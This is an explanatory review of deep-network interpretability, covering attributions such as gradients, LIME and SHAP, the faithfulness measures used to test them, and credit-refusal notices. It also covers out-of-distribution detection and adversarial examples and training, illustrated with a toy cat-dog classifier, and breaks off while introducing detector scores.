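# Explaining deep networks: interpretability, out-of-distribution detection and adversarial robustness

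## Explanations, unfamiliar inputs and adversarial examples: the basic ideas

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an answer by passing it through many layers of simple arithmetic. Instead of a programmer writing rules for the task, a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights, often millions of numbers, until its answers on a large collection of examples mostly match those people supplied. Such networks recognise objects, read medical scans and transcribe speech, often very accurately. But the weights do not explain the answers in terms people can understand, and good results on the training examples are weak evidence that the network will do well on other inputs.

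Interpretability is the study of how a network arrives at its decisions. Out-of-distribution detection identifies inputs unlike the training examples. Adversarial robustness concerns tiny, deliberate changes to an input that alter the network's decision.

### A network as a function

Take a small classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs. A photograph enters it as a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, each giving the brightness of one pixel in one colour on a scale from 0 to 1. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant and, in the commonest design, replaces a negative result with zero. The last layer produces one number per class, $f_{\text{cat}}(x)$ and $f_{\text{dog}}(x)$. These raw outputs are the logits, and the class with the larger one is the decision. A formula named softmax converts them into probabilities:

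$$p_{\text{cat}}(x) = \frac{e^{f_{\text{cat}}(x)}}{e^{f_{\text{cat}}(x)} + e^{f_{\text{dog}}(x)}}$$

"Score" here can mean either the logit or the probability. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the margin $f_{\text{cat}}(x) - f_{\text{dog}}(x)$. A margin of 0 gives a 50% probability of cat, and a margin of 3 gives about 95%.

Anyone who has the weights can repeat this calculation, but it leaves several questions unanswered. Why did the network classify this photograph as "cat"? What happens to a photograph of an aeroplane, which fits neither class, when the two probabilities must add up to one? How can a change to the pixels that nobody can see switch the answer from "cat" to "dog"?

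A miniature version helps with the arithmetic. Suppose the classifier has only three inputs, each between 0 and 1: how pointed the ears are, how long the muzzle is and how green the background is. Suppose also that training produced this margin:

$$m = 3 \times \text{ears} - 4 \times \text{muzzle} - 0.5 \times \text{green}$$

A cat photograph with values of 1 for ears, 0.25 for muzzle and 0.4 for green has a margin of 1.8, which softmax converts to a probability of 86% for cat.

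### Kinds of explanation

An attribution gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the decision. The gradient map is the simplest kind. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented it for images as a "saliency map", a picture showing the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. A large derivative means that a slight change to the pixel would change the score a lot. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used a cruder method, covering parts of the image and recording how the output changed.

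LIME and SHAP also work by varying the input, as Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, describe. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the network on them and fits a simple linear model to the answers. SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory: it adds the features one at a time, notes how much each one moves the score, and averages over every order of adding them. Both need some value to stand in for a feature that is "missing". That value is the baseline, for instance grey or a blur. In the miniature classifier, with 0.5 as the baseline for every feature, the results are these:

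| | Ears | Muzzle | Green background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in the photograph | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Gradient of the margin | +3.00 | −4.00 | −0.50 |
| SHAP attribution | +1.50 | +1.00 | +0.05 |

The SHAP numbers add up to 2.55, exactly the difference between the baseline's margin of −0.75 and the photograph's 1.8. (LIME, with the same baseline, would return the same numbers here because the miniature is linear. On a deep network the two can differ.) The muzzle matters most by the gradient, but the ears matter most by SHAP. Neither ranking is wrong, because the gradient measures the effect of a small further change, while SHAP measures how far each feature has moved the score from the baseline. The question "which feature mattered most?" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which of these is meant.

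A counterfactual explanation is a version of the input changed as little as possible to get a different decision. Lengthening this cat's muzzle from 0.25 to just over 0.70 changes the decision from "cat" to "dog". Blunting the ears would also work, but it takes a larger change, from 1 to below 0.4. On a real network, an optimisation algorithm has to search for the nearest such input. Another method, which Mohseni and colleagues attribute to Guidotti and co-workers, fits a small decision tree around the input, from which one can read both the rule behind the decision and the rules that would reverse it.

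A set of features is sufficient if holding them fixed guarantees the decision, whatever allowed values the other features take. To find such a set, an algorithm has to check the worst case. The ears and muzzle together are sufficient, because even the greenest background leaves a margin of 1.5 when both are fixed. The ears alone are not sufficient, because a long enough muzzle outweighs them.

All of these relate the input to the output without describing what happens in between. Other explanations describe the network's internal features. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes one procedure for captioning a single neuron. The procedure collects the images that activate the neuron most, writes captions for them, generates new images from each caption, and keeps the caption whose images activate the neuron most strongly. But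 one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, because networks can store more features than they have neurons. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that is meant to separate these features. It rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, and its training penalises both errors in reconstructing the original activations and the total activity in the list, so that only a few features are active at a time. The list may not include the concept an investigator is looking for.

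Finally, a model that produces text can produce an explanation in words, but it does so by the same process that generates the rest of its text, which is a reason for caution. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues wrote in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) that the language models of the time gave fluent explanations that were "entirely fabricated", and gave different ones when asked again.

The complaint depends on the difference between plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation, and faithfulness, which is how accurately it represents what the network does. Even formal definitions have blurred the two. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) counts an explanation of a single decision as valid if human users would rank it highly enough, which makes validity depend on plausibility.

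### Explaining afterwards, or building a readable model

These methods explain a network after it has been trained, so researchers call them "post-hoc". The alternative is to build a model that people can read directly, such as a decision tree, a short list of if-then rules, or a network that decides by comparing the input with stored examples. Kshirsagar writes in the 2026 overview *Trustworthy AI for Safety-Critical Perception and Decision Systems* that readable designs avoid the gap between a model and a separate explanation of it, but somewhat limit what the model can express.

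The miniature classifier is readable in this sense because it consists of only three weights. Models lose this property as they grow. Mohseni and colleagues point out that a single shallow decision tree is easy to follow, but a forest of many trees is not. A linear formula with 150,000 weights, one for each number in an ordinary colour photograph, would in principle be as transparent as the miniature, but it would be too long for anyone to follow.

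### Inputs from outside the training distribution

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, write $p_0$ for the distribution that supplies the training data and $p^*$ for the one the system meets in use. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that comes from a $p^*$ different from $p_0$. They worried less that a system would do badly on such inputs than that it would do so with high confidence. Several of them had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings mistranscribe noisy ones with near-certain confidence.

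The distributions can differ in more than one way. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answers do not. For example, the classifier trained on photographs might be given a cartoon of a cat, for which "cat" is still correct. In a semantic shift, a new class appears and no available answer is correct, as with the aeroplane. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to argue that a cat-dog classifier may be confidently wrong about an aeroplane that has the features that separate cats from dogs. In the miniature, if a tail fin registers as a perfectly pointed ear and there is no muzzle and no greenery, the margin is 3 and the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 95%, compared with 86% for the real cat.

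Mohseni and colleagues use "out-of-distribution sample" only for inputs that share no content with the training classes, which excludes the cartoon cat, while Li and colleagues count both shifts. Strictly, the definition concerns where an input came from, not how odd it looks. A strange photograph of a cat can still come from a sparse region of the training distribution. An OOD detector has no access to an input's origin, so it computes a number from the input and flags the input when that number crosses a threshold.

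The space of all possible inputs contains every way of setting 150,000 brightness values, and almost all of these look like television static. Realistic photographs occupy a thin region of that space, called the data manifold, and photographs of cats and dogs occupy a small part of that region. A photograph of an aeroplane lies on the manifold but far from the cats and dogs, while static lies off the manifold.

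### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the network's decision changes although the correct answer does not. To make this exact, let $c(x)$ be the network's decision on $x$ and $h(x)$ the class a competent person would give it. Start from an input that the network gets right, so $c(x) = h(x)$, and fix a small distance $\varepsilon$. Then $x'$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

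$$\|x' - x\|_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad h(x') = h(x), \qquad c(x') \ne c(x).$$

The subscript $p$ specifies the distance measure. With the common choice $p = \infty$, distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The definition is adapted from Huang and colleagues, who note that it does not require an adversary, since two ordinary misspellings in a medical record can reverse a network's output.

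*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) found that imperceptible changes to a test image could arbitrarily alter a network's prediction, and named the altered images "adversarial examples". Many of them also fooled networks with different designs or training examples, so the fault was not specific to one set of weights. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from pairs of images that look identical to people but that networks classify differently.

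*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the large effect of such small changes to the networks' linear nature, which a rough calculation can illustrate. Suppose the margin is a weighted sum of 150,000 pixel values, with weights of typical size 0.01. If each pixel moves by 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale, in the direction that favours "dog", the margin falls by about 5.9, easily enough to overturn a margin of 1.8. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the margin by only about 0.015, because the effects of the individual pixel changes nearly cancel. A network can therefore withstand random noise and still fail on a deliberately chosen change of the same size.

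This is also why an adversarial example need not look unfamiliar. The aeroplane is a long way from every training photograph, but the altered cat is, by definition, within $\varepsilon$ of an ordinary picture of a cat, and a person still sees a cat. It may still be unfamiliar in another sense. According to one explanation in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the perturbation pushes the input off the manifold of natural inputs, which a tiny step can do if the manifold is very thin. Whether a detector picks up that step depends on what it measures. The same review also reports that some adversarial images fool people who see them only briefly, so $h(x)$ has to be the judgement of someone with time to look properly.

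Adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations have very similar definitions. Both are nearby inputs that lead to a different decision, and the same search algorithm can find either. In practice, they are distinguished by the condition $h(x') = h(x)$, which an adversarial example must satisfy. If the search lengthens a cat's muzzle until the picture really shows a dog, a person can learn something about cats and dogs from the result. If the result still looks like the same cat, it also meets the bare definition of a counterfactual, but it is useless to most people as an explanation.

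### Adversarial training

The best-known defence is to train on the attacks. For each training picture, find the allowed change that makes the network's error as large as possible, then adjust the weights to make that worst error as small as possible, on average over all the pictures. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it as a minimisation over a maximisation. For $N$ training pictures it reads:

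$$\min_{w} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \ell\big(f_w(x^{(i)} + \delta),\, y^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $f_w$ for the network with those weights, $x^{(i)}$ for the $i$-th picture, $y^{(i)}$ for its correct label, and $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of allowed changes $\delta$, such as those that change no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. The loss $\ell$ grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker tries to solve the inner maximisation, and the trainer tries to solve the outer minimisation.

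Goodfellow and colleagues' attack solves the inner problem crudely, in a single step that changes every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and moves the picture back into $\mathcal{S}$ whenever it leaves. The networks they trained this way classified more than 89% of handwritten digits correctly against the strongest attacks in their tests, but only 46% of small colour photographs.

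The formula is appealing because it guarantees that if the loss is small for every allowed change, no allowed change can fool the network. This guarantee holds only if the algorithm finds the true inner maximum, and one that climbs step by step may stop at a lower peak. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. This is good evidence that higher peaks are hard to find by such methods, though they conceded that isolated ones could exist.

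The set $\mathcal{S}$ is a second limit. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that someone evading a copyright filter can rotate the image, a change that no small per-pixel budget covers. The formula doesn't cover the aeroplane at all, because the average runs over only the training pictures and their near neighbours, so adversarial training on cats and dogs places no direct constraint on how the network scores anything else.

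### How the problems came to share a list

Early surveys of AI safety did not treat interpretability, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection and adversarial robustness as companion problems. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues made distributional shift one of their five main research problems, but mentioned security against attackers and the transparency of models only in a closing list of related topics. In 2018 Huang and colleagues defined trustworthiness as certification plus explanation. They gave long chapters to adversarial attacks and interpretability, but covered OOD detection only in a short entry among the future challenges.

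By 2021 researchers were placing all of these topics in a single scheme. Hendrycks and colleagues put adversarial robustness under "Robustness", and anomaly detection and honest model outputs under "Monitoring". They also suggested links between the headings: detectors might help explain how an anomaly arose, and researchers might study adversarial attacks on unusual inputs. Mohseni and colleagues arranged the field in one table, which listed explanations as part of inherently safe design, adversarial training as a way to improve robustness, and the detection of OOD inputs and of attacks as run-time checks. Both groups put these topics together because any one of the failures could make a deployed system unsafe, and neither relied on a theory of how the failures are connected.

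Kshirsagar's overview goes further, describing explainability and robustness as "co-dependent properties of an integrated system" that researchers have mostly pursued separately. In this account, the two depend on each other largely through a human operator. A monitor flags an unfamiliar input, an explanation helps the operator judge it, and the operator's corrections make the system more robust over time. Kshirsagar proposes this as a way to build systems but reports no experiment that measures the dependence. Researchers still score explanations, detectors and robustness on separate tests, and Kshirsagar lists the lack of a common benchmark among the open problems.

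## Faithfulness: whether an explanation describes the network

The lack of a common benchmark starts with explanations themselves, because researchers do not agree on how to test whether an explanation is faithful.

### Plausible or faithful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urge researchers to say whether they are testing plausibility or faithfulness, since an explanation can have either one without the other. If someone explained the miniature cat-dog classifier's answer by pointing to the animal's whiskers, most people would accept that, but the explanation would be unfaithful because the classifier has no input for whiskers. An explanation that the grass in the picture counted slightly against "cat" seems implausible, because grass has nothing to do with being a cat, but it is faithful because the classifier gives green a weight of −0.5.

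A text generator trained on explanations that people have written can easily produce explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. It learns to write what people find convincing, and nothing in its training ties the text to the computation behind the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge, given a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing explanation, might believe the explanation describes how the model made the prediction.

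An explanation can help people make better decisions without describing how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the answers with the better-looking explanations and so do better at their task, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests should not involve human judgement at all, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation.

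That leaves tests on the network itself. Some researchers scramble its weights to see whether the explanation changes; many more alter the input and watch the score. Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind the tests in use:

- Two models that give the same answers reason in the same way.
- A model that gives similar answers to similar inputs is reasoning similarly about them.
- Each part of the input contributes independently of the others.

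They do not defend these assumptions, and the last one fails whenever words modify each other. They also expect every method to fail somewhere, because an explanation simplifies the model and loses information. They therefore see little value in finding one more counterexample and would prefer a graded measure, which could show, for example, that a method is faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering.

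### Three measures

Let $s(x)$ be the score of the class that the network chose for the input $x$, and let $R$ be the set of words that an explanation highlights. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two measures:

$$\text{sufficiency}(R) = s(x) - s(x_R), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness}(R) = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus R})$$

Here $x_R$ contains only the highlighted words and $x_{\setminus R}$ contains only the others. Sufficiency is the score lost when the network sees nothing but the highlighted words, so a low value is good. Comprehensiveness is the score lost when the highlighted words disappear, so a high value is good. (Both calculations feed the network fragments unlike the text it was trained on, which can distort the result.)

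For attributions, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed infidelity:

$$\text{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi \cdot I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\big)^2\Big]$$

In this formula, $\phi$ is the list of attributions and $I$ is a random change, which the test subtracts from the input. The product $\phi \cdot I$ is the drop in score that the attributions predict, and the square brackets contain the actual drop. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the two, so zero is perfect.

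In the miniature classifier, with the margin as the score, the gradient has an infidelity of zero for any input changes used in the test. If the muzzle grows by 0.2, the gradient of −4 predicts a drop of 0.8 in the margin, which is the actual drop. The SHAP values, 1.50, 1.00 and 0.05, are totals and must be converted to rates before they are used in the formula. Dividing each by its feature's difference from the baseline gives 3, −4 and −0.5, the same values as the gradient.

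The two agree because the miniature is linear. On a deep network, the explanation with the lowest infidelity depends on the changes the tester chooses, as Yeh and colleagues proved, so that choice can decide which method ranks first. The gradient is best if the test makes tiny changes to one feature at a time. If the test removes whole features one at a time, the best explanation comes from covering each part of the input in turn. If it removes random groups of features with a particular weighting, the Shapley values are best.

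DeYoung and colleagues' results raise a similar problem. They collected seven sets of texts in which people had marked the passages supporting each answer. They then ranked the words by LIME, by gradients and by attention, the weights with which a network combines information from different words. On film reviews, the attention ranking agreed better with the human markings, scoring 0.42 against 0.28 for LIME and 0.26 for a random ranking. But deleting LIME's top words lowered the network's score for its answer more, by an average of 0.19 against 0.13 for attention. This drop is called comprehensiveness, and it was larger for LIME in all seven collections, although attention was closer to the human markings in five of them. The results are good evidence that plausibility and faithfulness do not always go together in practice, but weaker evidence that LIME is more faithful in general. LIME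 builds its ranking from the network's outputs on altered inputs, so a test that alters inputs favours it.

### When the measures disagree

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can also disagree with each other. Take an imaginary network that reads the three-word film review "not only good" and gives it a score of 0.9 for "positive". Write A for "good", B for "only" and C for "not", so that the whole review is ABC. Suppose that A alone also scores 0.9 and B alone scores 0.5, while BC ("not only") scores 0.8 and AC ("not good") scores 0.3. Here are two possible explanations of the verdict:

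| Explanation | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| {A}, "good" | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |
| {B}, "only" | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |

{A} is the better explanation by sufficiency, because "good" alone gets the full score, but {B} is better by comprehensiveness, because removing "only" leaves "not good". Both calculations are correct and describe the same network.

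{A} has perfect sufficiency, but it is not a sufficient set in the strict sense, because adding "not" to "good" lowers the score to 0.3. The sufficiency measure covers only one alternative, in which the other words are absent.

One might suspect that the disagreement comes from the negation, which makes an added word lower the score. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that it does not. They constructed a network with four on-off features in which switching a feature on never lowers the score. With all four on, the score is 20, and switching off the features one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compared three attributions, using the two highest-ranked features of each as the highlighted set:

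| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different attribution scores best on each measure. The first attribution exactly predicts the effect of deleting any one feature, but its top two features produce only 1 point out of 20 on their own, because the features work jointly.

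Shanklin and colleagues analysed eight published tests and found that each specifies three things: which inputs to compare with the original, what counts as agreement between the explanation and the network, and how to combine the results into one number. For infidelity, the comparison inputs are random changes to the original, agreement means that the predicted drop in score is close to the actual drop, and the results are averaged. Sufficiency uses a single comparison input, the highlighted words alone, and agreement means a high score. A third test picks random groups of features and computes the correlation between their summed attributions and the drop in score when they are replaced.

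According to Shanklin and colleagues, the word "faithful" does not settle these choices. A faithful explanation must be accurate, but highlighting a word does not specify which claim has to be accurate. Highlighting "good" may mean that the word was enough for the verdict, or that the verdict depended on it. In the three-word review, the first claim is true and the second is nearly false. On this view, the tests measure different quantities, so they cannot be ranked as better or worse measures of the same one.

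This is convincing for the eight tests, but the result depends partly on the choice of tests. The analysis covers only tests that compare a fixed network's scores on different inputs, and leaves out tests that retrain the network. It also would not satisfy someone who thinks a faithful explanation has to match the steps inside the network. Shanklin and colleagues accept that such a person would have a different concept of faithfulness, and they limit their conclusion accordingly.

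### Reasons for refusing credit

The setting in which an explanation is used may settle choices that the word leaves open. Shanklin and colleagues tried this approach on credit refusals in the United States, where a lender must tell a refused applicant the principal reasons. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of the rule, *Interp 9*, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the CFPB thinks that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The requirement is meant to discourage lenders from discriminating and to help applicants improve their record or correct errors in it.

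In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons given for an adverse credit decision. It applies the Shapley calculation to the predicted log-odds of default, using as its baseline a reference applicant whom the model would approve. The factors with the largest contributions become the reasons.

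Nair and colleagues give an example with simulated data on 50,000 customers, in which the model refuses anyone whose predicted risk exceeds 25%. One refused applicant has a risk of 29.4%, compared with 1.6% for the reference. After grouping closely related measures, they attribute 59% of the difference to the length of the applicant's credit history and 36% to recent credit inquiries.

With the smaller contributions, these shares add up exactly to the whole difference. But *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that exact addition shows only that the method has accounted for the chosen comparison, not that the reference was appropriate. Grouping also loses detail, since a large contribution from a group of credit-card measures does not show whether the applicant's balance was too high or the credit limit too low.

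The choice of reference matters a great deal in Nair and colleagues' example. On the log-odds scale, the applicant missed the threshold by about 0.22 and the reference cleared it by about 3.02, so roughly 93% of the difference that the method divides up lies on the approved side of the threshold. The applicant therefore mostly learns how they differ from someone who passed very easily.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that a reference close to the threshold is justified here because the notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and the applicant needs to know where it fell short. They also cite an example in the official interpretation that compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The purpose of the notice is the stronger argument, because another official example uses the average of all applicants. Nair and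 colleagues' procedure allows a reference close to the threshold, and they list the nearest point on the decision boundary as an option, but their example does not use it.

The setting does not determine how to treat factors that act together. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high card use add 4 to the log-odds, but only in combination. Missed payments and recent inquiries independently add 3 and 2.5. The Shapley calculation splits the joint effect, assigning 2 each to credit history and card use, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the card-use figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If that figure was wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

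Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail when a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so each factor appears to have no effect. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave open how to treat joint effects. They also leave for later work what should count as agreement in these notices and how to combine the results.

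### What attributions cannot reveal about nearby inputs

Applicants often want to know whether a change would help: would a higher income have improved the score? A doctor may similarly want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP and similar methods cannot be relied on to answer such questions. Their theorem has four premises:

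- The method is complete: the attributions add up to $s(x)$ minus the average score over the baseline.
- The method is linear: if the network is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.
- The feature varies continuously, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes in question.
- The family of possible networks is rich enough to include any behaviour inside that range, combined with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it.

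SHAP meets the first two conditions. So does integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition.

Under these premises, for any attribution value and any behaviour near $x$, some network has both. A rule that reads only the attribution therefore cannot tell a network in which the feature helps from one in which it hurts. In statistical terms, for every such rule,

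$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Sensitivity is the guaranteed rate at which the rule detects a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the guaranteed rate at which it avoids a false alarm when the behaviour is absent. Deciding by a fair coin toss gives one half for each, so the two sum to one.

The reason is easiest to see with one feature, such as the pointedness of the ears. Let the baseline be 0.5 and the input 0.9. In one network, the score climbs steadily from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input and keeps climbing. In another, it climbs from 0 at the baseline to 2 at 0.7, then falls to 1 at the input and keeps falling. Completeness requires an attribution of +1 in both networks, because the score is 1 higher at the input than at the baseline. But slightly more pointed ears would raise the first score and lower the second. Linearity extends the argument to networks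 with many features.

Increasing a feature with a positive attribution may not increase the score, and a feature with an attribution of zero may still affect it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the results for patients' survival.

The theorem concerns worst-case networks, which real training may never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues addressed this limitation in two ways. They proved that, for a family of curves too simple for the theorem to apply, the attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time on average. They also trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close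 to chance in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images.

The image result needs careful interpretation because each "feature" was a single pixel. People usually read a heat map by its broad regions, which the experiment did not test. The results on tabular data are more troubling because each feature is something like a measurement or a credit record, and people do read those one at a time.

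Several things remain possible. If the model is linear, like the miniature classifier, all these methods recover its behaviour exactly. For sufficiently tiny changes, the gradient is reliable. And for larger changes, one can simply run the network on many altered inputs. Suppose that the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in a feature, and that the question is whether it moves by at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. Bilodeau and colleagues give a test that raises no false alarms and, after $n$ runs, detects a real effect with a probability of at least

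$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs give a 92% chance of detection for one feature. For ten features that may change together, the number of runs rises to roughly 20,000. This number grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method is infeasible for all the pixels of a photograph unless we know more about the network.

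Researchers can also build completeness into the network itself. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes an image classifier that bases its decisions on learned concepts, such as "wheel" or "yellow", from a sparse autoencoder inside the network. The concepts' contributions add up exactly to the score. In one example, "yellow" contributes 4.3% of the score for "school bus". Parchami-Araghi and colleagues call these explanations "faithful-by-design" and report that they outperform approximate measures of a concept's importance.

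Jacovi and Goldberg warn against accepting such claims without the tests that other explanations face. Caution is warranted here because the weights in the sum depend on the input, so removing yellow from the picture may not lower the score by 4.3%. The design guarantees an exact account of the score for this picture, which is an advantage over an approximation, but it doesn't guarantee that the account predicts how the score would change if the picture were altered.

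### Close to the network, far from the truth

Some explanations are small models, such as decision trees or linear formulas, that imitate the network. Researchers can test these surrogates directly by measuring their fidelity, which is how closely they reproduce the network's outputs. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found that a surrogate can have high fidelity and still predict real-world outcomes poorly.

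Eshbaugh trained a small network to predict people's medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The surrogate accounted for 92% of the variation in those predictions ($R^2$ = 0.92). On the actual costs, the network's $R^2$ was 0.87 and the surrogate's was only 0.67, lower than the 0.78 of a linear model fitted directly to the costs. The surrogate had reproduced the network's broad trend, including its errors, but missed the finer structure that made the network better than a linear model.

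The direction of this result is expected, because no linear surrogate can beat the best linear fit to the same data, but the size of the gap is suspicious. If both linear models were the best possible fits, the surrogate's extra error could come only from network mistakes that a linear formula could have predicted. On these figures, correcting those mistakes would raise the network's score from 0.87 to about 0.98, and ordinary training should have found such an easy improvement. Eshbaugh does not report the spread over repeated runs for this dataset, so the exact gap may be partly due to chance.

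A second experiment, on house prices in California, did report the spread. Eshbaugh trained on the middle 80% of the income range and tested on that range and both ends. The network predicted prices better than the surrogate in the middle range but worse in the top tenth. The surrogate's fidelity did not reflect this reversal, since it was around 0.65 in both ranges.

None of this makes a high-fidelity surrogate unfaithful, because faithfulness is about whether the surrogate describes the network, not the world. But it would be a mistake to use the surrogate to explain what drives insurance costs or why the network predicts them well.

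### Different measures for different purposes

The natural reply to this disagreement is that different purposes call for different measures. Shanklin and colleagues defend a version of this view, and DeYoung and colleagues also declined to put any one measure above the rest. The reply works well for the three-word review. An editor who wants to know which word to cut to reverse the verdict needs comprehensiveness, which picks out "only". Someone looking for a single word that would produce the same verdict needs sufficiency, which picks out "good".

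The credit notice is a harder test because its purposes are known but still do not determine how to treat joint effects. This is partly because one short list has to serve both purposes. To discourage discrimination, the list should include the factors that carried the most weight in the decision, but an applicant benefits most from learning which factors are worth correcting, and these can differ.

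A lender who can choose the reference and the measure after seeing the results could abuse that freedom by picking whichever combination gives the least embarrassing reasons. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution, including the reference and what it means for a feature to be absent. Publishing these choices would make such selection easier to spot, particularly if the lender had to commit to them in advance, but it would not show that the choices were right.

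Some explanations do poorly whatever purpose they are meant to serve. In one of DeYoung and colleagues' datasets, where the task is to check factual claims against a text, deleting the words that attention ranked highest lowered the score by 0.037, compared with 0.034 for random words. The two rankings tied on sufficiency at 0.122, and attention agreed with the human markings slightly less well than the random ranking did. An explanation that does about as well as chance on all these measures needs other evidence before anyone calls it faithful.

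Someone with a precise question about the network may not need an attribution. A lender who wants to know whether a higher income would have changed the decision can raise the income in the application and run the model again. Applicants usually cannot run the model, so they depend on the explanation the lender chooses.

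## Unfamiliar inputs: what out-of-distribution detectors measure

When the miniature cat-dog classifier calls an aeroplane a cat, a faithful explanation would correctly describe how the classifier reached that answer, but the user would first need a warning that the picture shows neither animal. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors are meant to give that warning. Most of them compute a number from a trained classifier's outputs or internal features. Researchers disagree about whether such a number can measure unfamiliarity at all.

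### New classes, new appearances and rare cases

Semantic and covariate shifts call for opposite responses. The classifier should refuse to label the aeroplane, which belongs to a new class, but it should usually label the cartoon cat as a cat. Likewise, a hospital with a new scanner would rather have a classifier that works on the new images than a detector that rejects them all.

Li and colleagues add that engineers design networks whose outputs stay the same under many such changes, for example when the whole picture moves to one side, so using those outputs to detect the changes works against the design. Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, found this problem in a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. By their measure of internal activity, stylised pictures of a class were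 much closer to ordinary pictures of that class than different ordinary classes were to each other. They suggest that reliable detection may need more than a score added to a finished network. But under a covariate shift, a good classifier should also keep pictures of the same class close together.

Researchers have not agreed on which kind of shift detectors should detect. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) call the task "notoriously ill-defined". They write that earlier researchers looked for new classes, while later ones wanted detectors to catch likely failures, including those caused by covariate shift.

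A Scottish Fold, a cat whose ears fold flat, is a rare case from the training distribution, not an example of either kind of shift. A detector of unusual inputs will still tend to flag it.

### Three detector scores

Let $f_k(x)$ be the logit for class $k$, $p_k(x)$ its softmax probability and $z(x)$ the list of features in the network's last layer before the logits. Three common scores are the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the energy and the squared Mahalanobis distance:

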